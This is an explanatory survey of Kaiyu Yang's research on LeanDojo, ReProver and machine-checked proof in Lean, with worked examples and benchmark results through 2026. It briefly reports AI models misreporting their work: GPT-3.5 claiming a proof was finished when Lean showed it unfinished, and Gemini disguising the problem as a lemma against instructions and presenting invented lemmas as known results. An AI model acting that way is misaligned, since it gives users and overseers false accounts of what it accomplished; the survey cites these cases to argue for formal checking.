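# Kaiyu Yang: LeanDojo and the case for machine-checked AI reasoning

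## Kaiyu Yang's research and how Lean checks a proof

Kaiyu Yang is a computer scientist who trains language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to write mathematical proofs that a separate program can check step by step. He led the work on LeanDojo, an open toolkit that connects language models to Lean, a programming language in which mathematicians write such proofs. He is also first author of the position paper *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (2024), in which he, Poesia and colleagues argued that AI will need proof-checking systems of this kind to master advanced mathematics.

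### From CoqGym to LeanDojo

Yang studied mathematics and computer science at Tsinghua University in Beijing, then took a master's degree at the University of Michigan. He began a doctorate at Princeton in 2018, according to his profile on The Org, an online staff directory. Jia Deng was his adviser there, and much of his early work was on computer vision and its datasets.

His research on proof goes back to CoqGym, a dataset he and Deng published in 2019 for training machine learning systems to work in Coq. Coq is a proof assistant, software in which people or AI write proofs that a computer checks step by step. On his personal website, Yang counts CoqGym among the first and largest datasets of its kind. He and Deng introduced it alongside ASTactic, a neural network that generated Coq proof steps as small programs.

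In 2022 Yang, Deng and Danqi Chen turned to proofs in ordinary English with a system called NLProofS. It takes a hypothesis and a set of supporting facts, and builds a tree that shows how to get from the facts to the hypothesis. For instance, a one-step tree would lead from "copper is a metal" and "metals conduct electricity" to "copper conducts electricity". Coq cannot check proofs written in English, so NLProofS guides its search for a proof with a learned verifier, a model trained to judge whether a conclusion follows from the facts offered. This check is weaker than Coq's because the verifier learned from examples and can be wrong, whereas Coq applies fixed rules of logic.

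LeanDojo followed in 2023, while Yang was a postdoctoral researcher at Caltech. It returned to exact checking, this time in Lean, and gave other researchers the tools, test problems and trained models to do the same. Yang joined Meta's Fundamental AI Research group (FAIR) in May 2024. MiroMind (2026), an AI company in Redwood City, California, announced in March 2026 that he had come from Meta to lead its Verifiable AI Lab, which works on code, mathematical proof and complex reasoning. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on proving programs correct, lists his affiliation as Apodex. Apodex is the newest AI company of Tianqiao Chen, the entrepreneur who also founded MiroMind, according to TMTPost's *陈天桥最新演讲*, a Chinese news report from November 2026.

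The common claim in this work is that people can trust a language model's reasoning more when an outside program checks it. A model can write a faulty proof as fluently as a sound one, so readers can learn little about whether a proof is correct from how well it is written. Yang's biography from his Caltech years, on Underline's conference speaker page *Kaiyu Yang*, described the aim more broadly as adding symbolic components to machine learning models so that they are easier to interpret and verify and need less data.

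### Formal and informal reasoning

Most mathematics is informal. Textbooks, research papers and chatbot answers mix ordinary language with symbols whose meaning depends partly on the surrounding words, and the reader fills in missing steps and decides whether the argument holds. Formal reasoning uses a fixed grammar for formulas and fixed rules for deriving one formula from another, so a program can check each step. Yang and colleagues compare this to chess or Go, where the rules determine which moves are legal. A formal system such as standard set theory can express almost all of mathematics, but formal proofs are much longer and harder to read because they must include every step, even those an informal proof would skip to focus on the main idea. Language models can make this worse. Yang describes their formal proofs as often correct but far too long and opaque, and he and four colleagues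 built ProofOptimizer, a system that shortens them, by as much as 87% on one set of problems.

Thomas Hales, the mathematician who proved the Kepler conjecture on the densest way to stack spheres, defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic (*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, 2026). A person could in theory do this by hand, but there are so many steps that in practice a computer does it. Hales's list of very large proofs that mathematicians have formalized includes those of the four-color theorem, the Kepler conjecture and Fermat's Last Theorem.

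### A small proof in Lean

The user of a proof assistant such as Lean states a theorem, which Lean displays as a goal. The user types a tactic, a command that carries out one proof step. Lean runs the tactic and either closes the goal or replaces it with new, ideally simpler goals. The process repeats until no goals remain. The proof state consists of the open goals and the facts available for proving them.

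Yang and colleagues use a very small theorem to introduce Lean, that 0 + n = n for every natural number n. Many textbooks would pass over it in silence. Whether it needs a proof at all depends on how one defines addition. In Lean a natural number is either zero or the successor of another natural number (the number that comes right after it), and two rules define addition:

- m + 0 = m
- m + (k + 1) = (m + k) + 1

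Both rules work on the number to the right of the plus sign. The first one gives n + 0 = n immediately. It does not give 0 + n = n, because there the number on the right is an unknown n, and neither rule applies until one knows whether n is zero or a successor. The proof therefore goes by induction. One shows that the claim holds for zero, then that whenever it holds for some number k it also holds for k + 1. Since counting up from zero reaches every natural number, the claim holds for them all. In Lean this takes a few lines:

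```lean
theorem zero_plus (n : Nat) : 0 + n = n := by
  induction n with
  | zero => rfl
  | succ k ih =>
    rw [Nat.add_succ]
    rw [ih]
```

The first line names the theorem `zero_plus`, introduces n as a natural number (`Nat`) and states the claim after the second colon. The word `by` means that tactics follow. At this point the proof state contains one fact, that n is a natural number, and one goal, `0 + n = n`.

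The tactic `induction n` replaces that goal with two. The goal for zero is `0 + 0 = 0`. The goal for a successor is `0 + (k + 1) = k + 1`, and it comes with a new fact, `0 + k = k`, named `ih` for "induction hypothesis".

The tactic `rfl`, short for "reflexivity", closes a goal when calculation gives the same result for both sides of the equation. The first rule of addition makes 0 + 0 equal to 0, so the goal for zero becomes 0 = 0 and `rfl` closes it, leaving only the goal for a successor.

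The tactic `rw`, short for "rewrite", replaces one side of a known equation with the other inside the goal. `Nat.add_succ` is the lemma in Lean's library for the second rule of addition. Rewriting with it turns `0 + (k + 1) = k + 1` into `(0 + k) + 1 = k + 1`. An existing lemma or definition that a proof step uses in this way is called a premise of the step. The last tactic, `rw [ih]`, uses the induction hypothesis to replace `0 + k` with `k`, which leaves `k + 1 = k + 1`. Lean automatically tries reflexivity after a rewrite, so this goal closes too. No goals remain, so the proof is finished.

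Lean reports a failed tactic immediately. If the user had typed `rfl` for the successor goal straight away, Lean would have returned an error, because calculation alone cannot reduce 0 + k to k while k is unknown. The user could then have tried something else. Li and colleagues describe the same loop with a language model in place of the human user. The model receives the open goal and the available facts, issues a tactic, gets back the new goals or an error, and continues until it has closed every goal or stops trying.

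### Statements as types, proofs as expressions

Lean checks whether a proof is correct by type checking, a method that programming languages have long used to catch mistakes in programs. In many languages, every expression has a type, which records what kind of thing it is. The expression 3 + 4 has the type "number", and the expression "hello" has the type "text". A function's type records what it takes and what it returns, so a function that counts the letters in a word takes text and returns a number. Before running a program, the computer can check that the types fit together, and it rejects a program that tries to take the square root of "hello".

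Lean extends the idea to mathematics by treating every statement as a type whose members are the statement's proofs. For example, 2 + 2 = 4 is a type, and any proof of it is an expression of that type. The statement 2 + 2 = 5 is also a type, but it has no members because it has no proof. Logicians call this match between proofs and programs the Curry–Howard correspondence.

A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that takes a proof of A and returns a proof of B. A proof that 0 + n = n for every n is also a function. Given the number 5, it returns a proof that 0 + 5 = 5. Induction builds such a function from a proof for zero and a way of turning a proof for any k into a proof for k + 1. The function produces the proof for 5 by starting with the proof for zero and applying the conversion five times.

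The tactics in the example build an expression of this kind. When the last goal closes, the expression is complete and should have the type `0 + n = n` for every n. Lean checks the proof by working out the expression's type and comparing it with the theorem. If the two match, the proof is correct. If a function in the expression needs a proof of A but receives a proof of something else, the types don't match and the check fails.

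The kernel, the small core program of the proof assistant, performs this final check. Tactics can be large and complicated, and anyone may write new ones, so some will contain mistakes. The kernel checks the expression a tactic produces, however it was produced, so a faulty tactic can't get a false theorem accepted as long as the kernel itself is sound. This also applies to proofs by language models. A model may have guessed a tactic or copied it from a similar problem, but the kernel checks the finished expression just as it would if a mathematician had typed it.

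### Mathlib and the translation into Lean

Proving everything from the two rules of addition would take far too long, so mathematicians who use Lean build on Mathlib, a shared library of formal definitions and proved theorems, much as programmers build on other people's code. Mathlib contained 82,847 definitions and 161,483 theorems when Yang and colleagues described it in December 2024. By November 2026 it had passed two million lines of code, according to the mathematician Mitchell Taylor, who writes in *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) that it covers most of undergraduate mathematics, a substantial part of what graduate students learn and some research topics. Its size helps anyone who knows where to look, but it also creates the problem of premise selection, which means choosing from the whole library the few premises that will help with the goal at hand.

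Most mathematics exists only in informal form, and someone has to translate it before Lean can check anything. Autoformalization is the automatic version of that translation. Take the sentence "the sum of two even integers is even". With Mathlib's definition of "even", it becomes:

```lean
theorem even_sum (a b : Int) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) : Even (a + b)
```

Here `a` and `b` are integers, `ha` and `hb` are the assumptions that each is even, and the claim comes after the last colon. This translates only the statement, not its proof. To prove it, a system may translate an existing informal proof or search for a new one.

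Even the statement can be difficult to formalize, because informal texts leave things unstated. For LeanEuclid, a benchmark released in 2024, Yang and his colleagues translated the first book of Euclid's *Elements* into Lean by hand and found ambiguities in a text that people have studied for more than two thousand years. The task was hard for the AI models of the time, but models have improved a great deal since. In February 2026 Taylor and a colleague, Jaume de Dios Pont, began formalizing their research papers with language models, and within a month they had two in Lean. More than a dozen mathematicians in their community have now done the same. Taylor uses "autoformalization" only when the model writes the Lean code with little human input, and "semi-autoformalization" when a person guides the definitions and statements.

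### Proofs about programs

Lean is a programming language as well as a proof assistant, so a theorem in Lean can be about a program. Such a theorem first needs a specification, a formal statement of what the program is supposed to do. Li and colleagues give the example of a function that must find the one number that appears only once in a list of whole numbers. The specification includes a precondition, which requires that every number in the list appears once or twice and that exactly one appears once. It also includes a postcondition, which requires that the number returned appears once in the list and every other number appears twice. For the list 4, 7, 4, the only correct answer is 7.

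Formal verification means proving, by machine-checked means, that a program meets its specification. If P is the precondition, Q the postcondition and C the program, the theorem to prove is

∀ x, P(x) → Q(x, C(x))

or in words: for every input x that satisfies P, the output of C on x satisfies Q. Programmers more often rely on tests, which run the program on a selection of inputs and compare the results with the right answers. A test can reveal a mistake on the inputs that someone thought to try. The theorem covers every list that satisfies the precondition, however long. It is silent about all other lists. The function in the example returns 0 when it finds no number that appears only once, which would be a wrong answer for the list 4, 4, but the precondition excludes that list and the proof does not have to deal with it.

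Such proofs are much longer than the one for 0 + n = n. Even the small function above requires extra lemmas about filtering lists and about which numbers belong to them, and the specification doesn't indicate what those lemmas should be. Li and colleagues' prover is a language model that breaks a verification goal into lemmas and then proves them one at a time. They tested it on 427 tasks from three collections. The proofs it found averaged between 130 and 167 lines, depending on the collection, and the longest was 680 lines.

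## LeanDojo and ReProver: teaching a language model to prove theorems

By 2023 several companies had trained language models to write proofs in Lean. Researchers elsewhere could not easily reproduce or extend the work, because the companies kept their code and training data private and the most demanding system needed thousands of days of computing on GPUs, the chips that train language models. In *LeanDojo*, Yang, Swope and colleagues (2023) openly published a large collection of theorems for training and testing, tools for working with Lean, and a trained prover called ReProver, which took about a week to train on one GPU. Yang (2023) announced the release on a Lean forum that June in *Releasing LeanDojo*, writing that as far as the team knew, LeanDojo's provers were the first open-source ones built on language models.

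### What LeanDojo does

The first of LeanDojo's two functions is to turn Lean code into training data. A Lean file contains the tactics a mathematician typed but not the proof states between them, which Lean computes when it runs the file. LeanDojo records the state before and after each tactic, along with the premises the tactic uses and where the library defines them. Identifying the premises was harder because people refer to them by short names. For example, `mod_self` may stand for `nat.mod_self`, and Lean works out the full name from the context. Yang and colleagues modified Lean to record how it resolves each name. They use the modified version only to collect data, so a mistake in it can't cause Lean to accept a false proof.

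The second function lets a model work through a proof in Lean as a human user would. The model sends tactics as text and receives the resulting proof states as text. An earlier tool, lean-gym, did the same but rejected 21.1% of correct human proofs because it did not recreate the exact setting in which each proof was written. In one proof about buffers, the short name `read` referred to `buffer.read`, but under lean-gym Lean interpreted it as a different `read` and reported an error. LeanDojo inserts its own code where the proof belongs in the file, so names keep their meaning. It rejected only 1.4% of the same proofs.

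Such errors make a prover look weaker than it is and mislead any model that learns from Lean's replies. The 1.4% figure is for Lean 3, the version then in wide use. According to LeanDojo's *Limitations and Caveats*, the team did not repeat the measurement on Lean 4.

Yang and colleagues also connected ChatGPT to LeanDojo and asked ChatGPT to prove that a + b + c = a + c + b. The GPT-3.5 version made a series of valid rewrites that led back to the original goal, then wrote that it had proved the theorem, even though LeanDojo's last reply had marked the proof as unfinished.

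### How ReProver proves that gcd(n, n) = n

ReProver is short for "retrieval-augmented prover". Earlier provers received only the current proof state as input, so they relied on names of useful lemmas memorized during training and had little chance of using a lemma that wasn't in their training data. The whole library is far too large to fit into a model's input, so ReProver first searches the library for a few promising premises and gives them to the model along with the state.

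The paper's example is the theorem that the greatest common divisor of a number and itself is that number, or gcd(n, n) = n. Lean's library defines gcd by two rules, in which "mod" gives the remainder after division:

- gcd(0, y) = y
- gcd(x + 1, y) = gcd(y mod (x + 1), x + 1)

The human proof has five tactics:

| Tactic | Effect |
|---|---|
| `cases n` | Splits the goal in two: gcd(0, 0) = 0 and gcd(k + 1, k + 1) = k + 1 |
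| `unfold gcd` | Closes the first goal by the first rule |
| `unfold gcd` | Turns the second goal into gcd((k + 1) mod (k + 1), k + 1) = k + 1 |
| `rewrite mod_self` | Turns it into gcd(0, k + 1) = k + 1 |
| `apply gcd_zero_left` | Closes it |

The fourth tactic depends on `mod_self`, a lemma from another file, which states that n mod n = 0. Suppose ReProver has completed the first three steps and needs this one. It proceeds as follows:

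1. A neural network called the retriever converts the text of the proof state into a vector, a long list of numbers. It has already done the same for every premise in the library.
2. ReProver ranks the available premises by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. It is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles.
3. It joins the top 100 premises to the state and cuts the text off at a fixed length. Only about 10 to 15 premises fit.
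4. A second network, the tactic generator, reads this text and writes 64 candidate tactics, each with a probability. If `mod_self` is among the premises, the generator can use the name even if it never saw it in training.
5. LeanDojo runs the candidates in Lean. Some fail, and the rest lead to new proof states.

ReProver then repeats the process from the state with the highest score, a method called best-first search. A state's score is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities of the tactics that led to it, which ranks states by the product of those probabilities. Suppose two tactics have probabilities 0.6 and 0.3. The search follows the first. If the best next tactic there has a probability of 0.4, the product for that path falls to 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and the search switches to the path at 0.3. The search stops when no goals remain or time runs out.

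### Training the retriever

A Lean proof can use only premises defined earlier in the same file or in imported files. This prevents circular arguments. `gcd_self`, the theorem in the example, comes after `gcd_zero_left`, so the proof of `gcd_zero_left` can't use it. LeanDojo works out from the code which premises are accessible to each theorem, and the retriever ranks only those. On average, this cuts the number of candidates from 130,262 to 33,160.

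The retriever learns from human proofs. For each proof state, the training data supplies a premise that the human used at that point and several that the human did not use. Training adjusts the network to bring the similarity close to 1 for right premises and 0 for wrong ones, by minimizing the loss

L = Σᵢ Σⱼ (lᵢⱼ − cos(sᵢ, pⱼ))²

Here sᵢ is a proof state, pⱼ is a premise, and lᵢⱼ is 1 if the premise is right for that state and 0 if it is wrong. Take one state with three premises and some invented similarities. The right premise has a similarity of 0.8, and two wrong ones have 0.5 and 0.1. The loss is

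(1 − 0.8)² + (0 − 0.5)² + (0 − 0.1)² = 0.04 + 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.30

Most of the loss comes from the wrong premise at 0.5, so training mainly lowers that premise's score. A premise picked at random from the library will usually resemble the one at 0.1. The network learns little from such a premise because it is easy to rule out, as a lemma about topology is when the right one is about remainders. In early experiments with random wrong premises, the retriever often confused the right premise with others from the same file. Yang and colleagues therefore took one of the three wrong premises for each state from the right premise's own file, and called these in-file negatives.

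### Test results in 2023

LeanDojo Benchmark contains 98,734 theorems and their proofs from Mathlib, with 2,000 set aside for the final test. Choosing the test theorems at random makes the test too easy, because Mathlib has many groups of nearly identical theorems. For instance, two neighboring lemmas about quaternions have the same one-line proof, so a model that saw one in training can prove the other from memory. Yang and colleagues therefore made a second split of the data, `novel_premises`, in which the human proof of every test theorem uses at least one premise that appears in no training proof.

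They gave each prover one attempt per theorem, with a limit of 10 minutes. The share it proves under these conditions is its pass@1:

| Prover | Random split | `novel_premises` |
|---|---|---|
| ReProver | 51.2% | 26.3% |
| ReProver without retrieval | 47.6% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4 | 29.0% | 7.4% |
| `tidy` | 23.8% | 5.3% |

`tidy` is a Lean tactic that tries to finish a proof with hand-written rules. GPT-4 received no special training and proposed 35 tactics for each state. It did much worse than ReProver, even though its training data may have included many of the proofs, which were already public on GitHub. ReProver had 299 million parameters, which was small even for its time, and took five days to train on a single GPU.

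Retrieval added 3.6 percentage points on the random split and 3.1 on `novel_premises`, or 72 and 62 more theorems out of 2,000. The gain is modest but probably real, since the team found gains of 4.1 and 3.7 points when they repeated the experiment in Lean 4. The results give only mixed support to the idea behind ReProver. If earlier provers were weak mainly because they could not use unfamiliar lemmas, retrieval should have helped most on `novel_premises`. The relative gain was larger there (13% against 8%), but the gain in percentage points was slightly smaller. Both versions of ReProver scored about half as well on `novel_premises` as on the random split. The version without retrieval still proved 23.2% of the `novel_premises` theorems, perhaps by finding proofs that avoid the unfamiliar premise or by guessing its name.

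The retriever was also not very accurate. Its top ten results included 38.4% of the right premises on the random split and 27.6% on `novel_premises`. A standard keyword search found 17.2% and 15.5%. Only 10 to 15 premises fit into the generator's input, so the right one was often missing. The experiment therefore can't show how much a good retriever would have helped.

ReProver also found the first Lean proofs of 33 theorems in MiniF2F, a set of school competition problems, and 39 in ProofNet, a set of undergraduate exercises. (The paper's introduction gives a total of 65, but the itemized counts add up to 72.) Only three of the ProofNet proofs depended on retrieval. The new proofs helped ProofNet's maintainers find and fix mistakes in the formal statements of seven theorems.

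### From single steps to whole proofs

Yang and two Caltech colleagues next made ReProver available to people writing proofs. *Lean Copilot* (Song, Yang and Anandkumar, 2024) describes a tool that runs the model inside Lean, even on a laptop without a GPU. It can suggest the next tactic, list useful premises or search for a complete proof. On theorems from the textbook *Mathematics in Lean*, the search automated 74.2% of proof steps on average, compared with 40.1% for Aesop, Lean's rule-based search tool. Lean Copilot's search adds the model's suggestions to Aesop, so the difference comes from the model.

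Kumarappan, Tiwari and colleagues (2024), another Caltech team, which did not include Yang, tried to extend ReProver beyond Mathlib. In *LeanAgent*, they trained ReProver's retriever on one Lean project after another, starting with those that had the most easy theorems. LeanAgent proved 155 theorems that the projects' authors had left unproved. The paper emphasizes advanced mathematics, but its percentages imply that 99 of the 155 were MiniF2F competition problems, while five of the more specialized projects contributed one theorem each. The percentages also imply that ReProver proved 127 theorems without the extra training.

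By 2025 many researchers had turned to models that write a whole proof at once. These models need far more examples than Mathlib can supply. *Goedel-Prover* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a project that Yang advised, used language models to translate informal problems into 1.64 million formal statements. An existing prover then made 16 attempts at each statement, Lean checked them, and the correct proofs became training data for a new prover. The team repeated this for eight rounds, each time with the latest prover, and collected proofs of more than 800,000 statements. Given 32 attempts at each MiniF2F problem (pass@32), Goedel-Prover solved 57.6%, compared with 50.0% for the best previous whole-proof model.

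When people checked a sample of the translated statements that remained unproved, over 80% did not match the original problem. In *Goedel-Prover-V2*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025), including Yang, trained a better translator. When the prover failed on a hard theorem, they also extracted the unfinished goals from its attempt and used them as easier practice problems. They taught the model to revise rejected proofs using Lean's error messages, up to twice per proof. The larger version solved 88.1% of MiniF2F at pass@32, and 90.4% with self-correction. ReProver had solved 26.5% in 2023, though with a single attempt per problem and in Lean 3.

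Yang's team also used MiniF2F to test ProofOptimizer, its system for shortening proofs, where it achieved the 87% reduction. The model learned to shorten proofs without human examples, through reinforcement learning and repeated rounds of training on its own successes (*ProofOptimizer*, 2025). The shorter proofs also ran faster in Lean, and training on them made a prover better at finding new proofs.

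### Searching Mathlib

Yang also returned to premise selection, this time mainly for human users. Earlier search engines for Mathlib worked best with a full description of a theorem, but people tend to ask looser questions, such as whether a fact follows from what they have already shown. For *Lean Finder*, Lu, Emond and colleagues (2025) collected 693 real questions from Lean's forum and GitHub, sorted them into five kinds, and had GPT-4o write 582,102 imitations with known answers. They trained their search engine on these and other queries. In a test, real users approved of Lean Finder's results in 81.6% of cases, compared with 56.9% for Lean Search, an earlier engine.

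A search engine that works better for people does not necessarily help an AI prover. In *Lean Finder V2*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave different search engines to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and tested it on hard algebra problems. It solved 34.0% without a search engine, 30.7% with the original Lean Finder and 39.3% with the new version. The agent already knew much of Mathlib and could search its files directly, so weak results took effort away from the proof. The new version added 5.3 percentage points, somewhat more than retrieval had added to ReProver.

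A notice in LeanDojo's code repository marks the original library as deprecated and directs new projects to LeanDojo-v2. The paper *LeanDojo-v2* (Hsiang, George and colleagues, 2026), which Yang did not co-author, presents the new version as a single package for extracting data, training models and proving theorems. It still uses LeanDojo to extract data, but it runs tactics through a separate tool called Pantograph.

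### Provers in 2026

The benchmarks from the ReProver period are now nearly solved. PutnamBench collects problems from the Putnam, a very hard North American math competition for undergraduates. The first Goedel-Prover solved 7 of these problems in early 2025, and Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 86 that summer. By January 2026, Aleph Prover had solved 668 of 672, according to the leaderboard in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026).

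Some of the strongest systems no longer use a model specially trained for Lean. *LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) used Google's general-purpose Gemini 3.1 Pro to solve all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam in Lean. At least two other systems, Axiom and Numina-Lean-Agent, have also solved all 12. The median human score that year was 2 points out of 120. Gemini on its own solved none of the problems in 128 attempts at each, and Goedel-Prover-V2 also solved none.

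LEAP first writes an informal proof, translates it into Lean and revises it in response to Lean's errors, using a search engine to find premises. If that fails, it plans a set of lemmas and writes a Lean proof of the theorem that assumes them. Lean checks that the theorem follows from the lemmas. A language model then judges whether the lemmas are easier than the theorem, which Lean can't do. Without this review, LEAP failed on one of the Putnam problems in eight runs. In one of those runs, it proposed a lemma identical to the statement it was trying to prove. LEAP stores every lemma so other parts of the proof can use it.

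Kung and colleagues also tested how much Lean's error messages help different models, using the easier half of a new set of 60 olympiad problems. Gemini solved 20.0% with 128 separate attempts at each problem, but 36.6% with a single attempt and up to 20 corrections. Goedel-Prover-V2's score fell from 10.0% to 6.6% with the same change. Learning from the errors takes broader skills, such as interpreting the messages and keeping track of earlier attempts, which training on proofs alone may not teach.

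The full LEAP system solved 83.3% of the easier half and 56.7% of the harder half. It solved every problem in algebra and number theory but only 2 of the 14 in geometry, which is difficult to express in Lean without specialized tools.

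## Does mathematical AI need formal proof?

In late 2024, language models could solve many school competition problems but had made little progress on harder mathematics. Yang and colleagues argued in a position paper that December that more training of the same kind would not be enough. They said AI would need formal systems such as Lean to learn advanced mathematics and to show that its results were right.

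### The argument from data and grading

Yang and colleagues' example of the informal approach is NuminaMath, a language model that won a prize in July 2024 by solving 29 of 50 new high-school problems. Its makers had trained it on about 860,000 problems with worked solutions. For school mathematics, such solutions are easy to find online or write. They are scarce for research mathematics, and a really new problem has none. They point out that by the time a field has plenty of worked examples, there may not be much research left to do in it.

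Grading is the other difficulty. A program can grade a numerical answer by comparing it with an answer key, but this doesn't work for proofs. Two correct proofs of a theorem may look nothing alike, and a faulty one may be wrong in only one step. Experts can read proofs, but they are slow and sometimes disagree, as they have for years over a proposed proof of the abc conjecture in number theory. A language model can grade faster, but research up to 2024 suggested that models were poor at finding their own mistakes.

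A proof assistant helps with both problems. It can check a proof of a theorem that nobody has proved before, so a model can learn without a human solution to copy. After training, the same check catches invented steps in the model's proofs. Formal proofs are much scarcer than informal ones, and one collection from six formal languages came to only 500 megabytes, but the hope was that models would produce their own.

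### Expert iteration and AlphaProof

The usual way to do this is expert iteration, which Goedel-Prover used for eight rounds of training. After each round, the correct proofs become training data, and the improved model tries the statements that are still unproved.

Suppose a model proves 200 of 1,000 statements in the first round. After training on those proofs, it might prove another 100, and then another 30. Yang and colleagues note that the gains tend to shrink after a few rounds. One likely reason is that the remaining statements are too hard for the model to prove even once, so they provide no new training data.

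AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, used expert iteration on a far larger scale. It started with one million informal competition-style problems, which a language model translated into 100 million formal statements. Many automatic translations are wrong, but a wrong translation is still a precise statement that may be true or false, so AlphaProof tried both to prove and to disprove each one and could learn from either result. In 2024, with a companion system for geometry, it became the first AI to reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for high-school students.

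AlphaProof had a million human-written problems to start from, but research mathematics has no such supply. Yang and colleagues suggested that AI could invent its own conjectures and practice on them. A system called Minimo had done this, but only in small domains with a few dozen axioms, and its progress began to level off within five rounds. Formal training therefore also lacks data at the research frontier, though it is short of good statements rather than solutions.

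### From "indispensable" to "an important complement"

The authors have made this claim with varying force. In 2024 they called formal reasoning "indispensable" for taking AI in mathematics to the next level. In the conference version, *Position*, Yang, Poesia and colleagues (2025) called it "an indispensable component". In the conclusion of their February 2026 article in *Communications of the ACM*, a computer science magazine, they called it "an important complement".

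Their proposal changed less than these words suggest. The 2024 paper already described the two approaches as complementary, and all three versions propose that AI combine them. For example, a model could reason in English and translate only some of the steps into Lean. The choice of word still affects how to test the claim. If formal reasoning is indispensable, AI should not get far in advanced mathematics without it, whereas a complement only has to make AI better.

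### Gold medals without Lean

In 2024 Yang and colleagues left open whether informal models could solve olympiad problems, which require proofs. Within eight months, in July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal, and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. Google DeepMind stressed that its model worked directly from the official problems and finished within the students' 4.5-hour time limit. The year before, experts had to translate the problems into Lean for AlphaProof, which needed up to three days for some of them.

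The 2025 medals show that a model can find and write difficult proofs without working in a formal system. People graded those proofs, though, so the medals aren't evidence that AI can do without an outside check.

Researchers also have practical reasons to work on informal reasoning. General-purpose models improve so fast that a specialized prover may be out of date soon after its makers finish it. On the 2025 Putnam, for instance, the general-purpose Gemini, working within LEAP, far outperformed the specialized Goedel-Prover-V2. Lean's feedback is also limited because it can show that a step failed but doesn't explain, as a good teacher would, which idea was mistaken and what to try instead.

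These reasons don't rule out using formal tools later. The internet has many proofs but few records of someone working out where a proof goes wrong, so judging proofs may be harder for models to learn than writing them. If so, informal training will eventually need a more reliable grader.

### Six levels of theorem proving

Yang and colleagues also proposed a scale for measuring progress, modeled on the levels of automation for self-driving cars. For theorem proving it runs from 0 to 5. Benchmarks at the time stopped at level 3, and the authors described level 5 as "categorically out of reach" for any existing system.

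At level 4, a system has to plan a whole formalization project, including choosing definitions and breaking the main result into lemmas. The authors named Fermat's Last Theorem as an example of a project that benchmarks failed to capture. In 2026 Claude formalized a proof of it in 11 days with limited human guidance, producing 13 million lines, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*. The authors also expected level 4 systems to formalize recent research papers. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that formalized all seven target theorems from two such papers, both about problems posed by Paul Erdős, a mathematician whose open problems have become a popular test for AI.

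| Level | Capability | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Checking formal proofs | Already achieved by 2024 |
| 1 | Suggesting lemmas, definitions and proof steps to people | Achieved |
| 2 | Automating proofs in one domain with hand-written tactics | Already achieved by 2024 |
| 3 | Proving simple theorems in any domain | Achieved; the main benchmarks are nearly solved |
| 4 | Carrying out formalization projects autonomously | Achieved for research papers; limited human guidance for Fermat's Last Theorem |
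| 5 | Solving problems and discovering mathematics beyond the human level | Achieved for some long-standing open problems |

The paper said only that level 5 was out of reach for the systems of 2024, so the arrival of level 5 two years later doesn't contradict it. The paper also made a riskier prediction, that if AI began to make discoveries autonomously, it would do so inside a formal system, because checking the results would otherwise take too much work.

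### Formal search on open problems

Some discoveries have fit this prediction. In January 2026 Aristotle, a system from the AI company Harmonic, solved Erdős problem 728. This was the first recognized case of AI autonomously solving an Erdős problem with no earlier solution in the literature. Aristotle produced the proof in Lean, and a prose version followed (*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, 2026). Informal reasoning still played a part, because Aristotle built on a response from GPT-5.2 Pro, a general-purpose model.

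Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues published the first large test in May 2026, in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*. The team, mostly from Google DeepMind, included Swarat Chaudhuri, one of Yang's co-authors on the position paper. Their system attempted 353 open Erdős problems and solved 9, for a few hundred dollars of computing per solved problem. It also proved 44 of 492 open conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS).

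The system starts from a Lean file in which `sorry` stands in for the missing proof. Lean provisionally accepts `sorry` as a proof of any goal, so a model can write an outline first and fill the gaps later. One example is Erdős problem 125, open since 1996. It concerns the numbers that use only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9 and so on) and those that use only 0 and 1 in base 4 (0, 1, 4, 5, 16 and so on). The question is whether the sums of one number from each list make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers up to N, for all large enough N.

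In the team's example run, Gemini answered no and outlined a proof with four lemmas. AlphaProof proved three of them. Gemini broke the fourth into simpler lemmas, which AlphaProof also proved. No `sorry` remained, so Lean had checked the whole proof.

The failed attempts support the position paper's concern about hallucination. Gemini often moved the entire difficulty into one lemma that was a slightly reworded version of the problem, even after the team told it not to. It also presented some unproved lemmas as known results, but the team checked and found that they were invented. A reader of a prose proof might have missed either flaw, but in Lean the remaining `sorry` showed that the proof was incomplete.

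The team then tested simpler versions of the system on the nine solved problems. Gemini with only Lean's feedback solved all nine, though it cost two to five times as much as the full system on two of them. Neither AlphaProof alone nor smaller Gemini models with Lean's feedback solved any. Formal checking was useful, but a strong general-purpose model had to supply the ideas.

Even the full system solved under 3% of the Erdős problems, and its successes were mostly in areas that Mathlib covers well. It is hard to say whether an informal search, in ordinary language, would have done better. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes one that covered 700 Erdős conjectures listed as open and produced 13 results after expert review. According to the survey, some of the 13 were earlier solutions that the AI had found in the literature, and some of the 700 may not have been open.

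### Discoveries made outside Lean

Other discoveries began in ordinary mathematical language. Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system based on the general-purpose model Gemini Deep Think, autonomously proved one of the theorems in *LeanMarathon* before it was formalized in Lean.

OpenAI's release of October 2026 was much larger. It contained 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog Xena. *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, counts 377 results and reports that almost all came from a simple prompt. For about 38 of the theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result, and OpenAI never claimed that it did.

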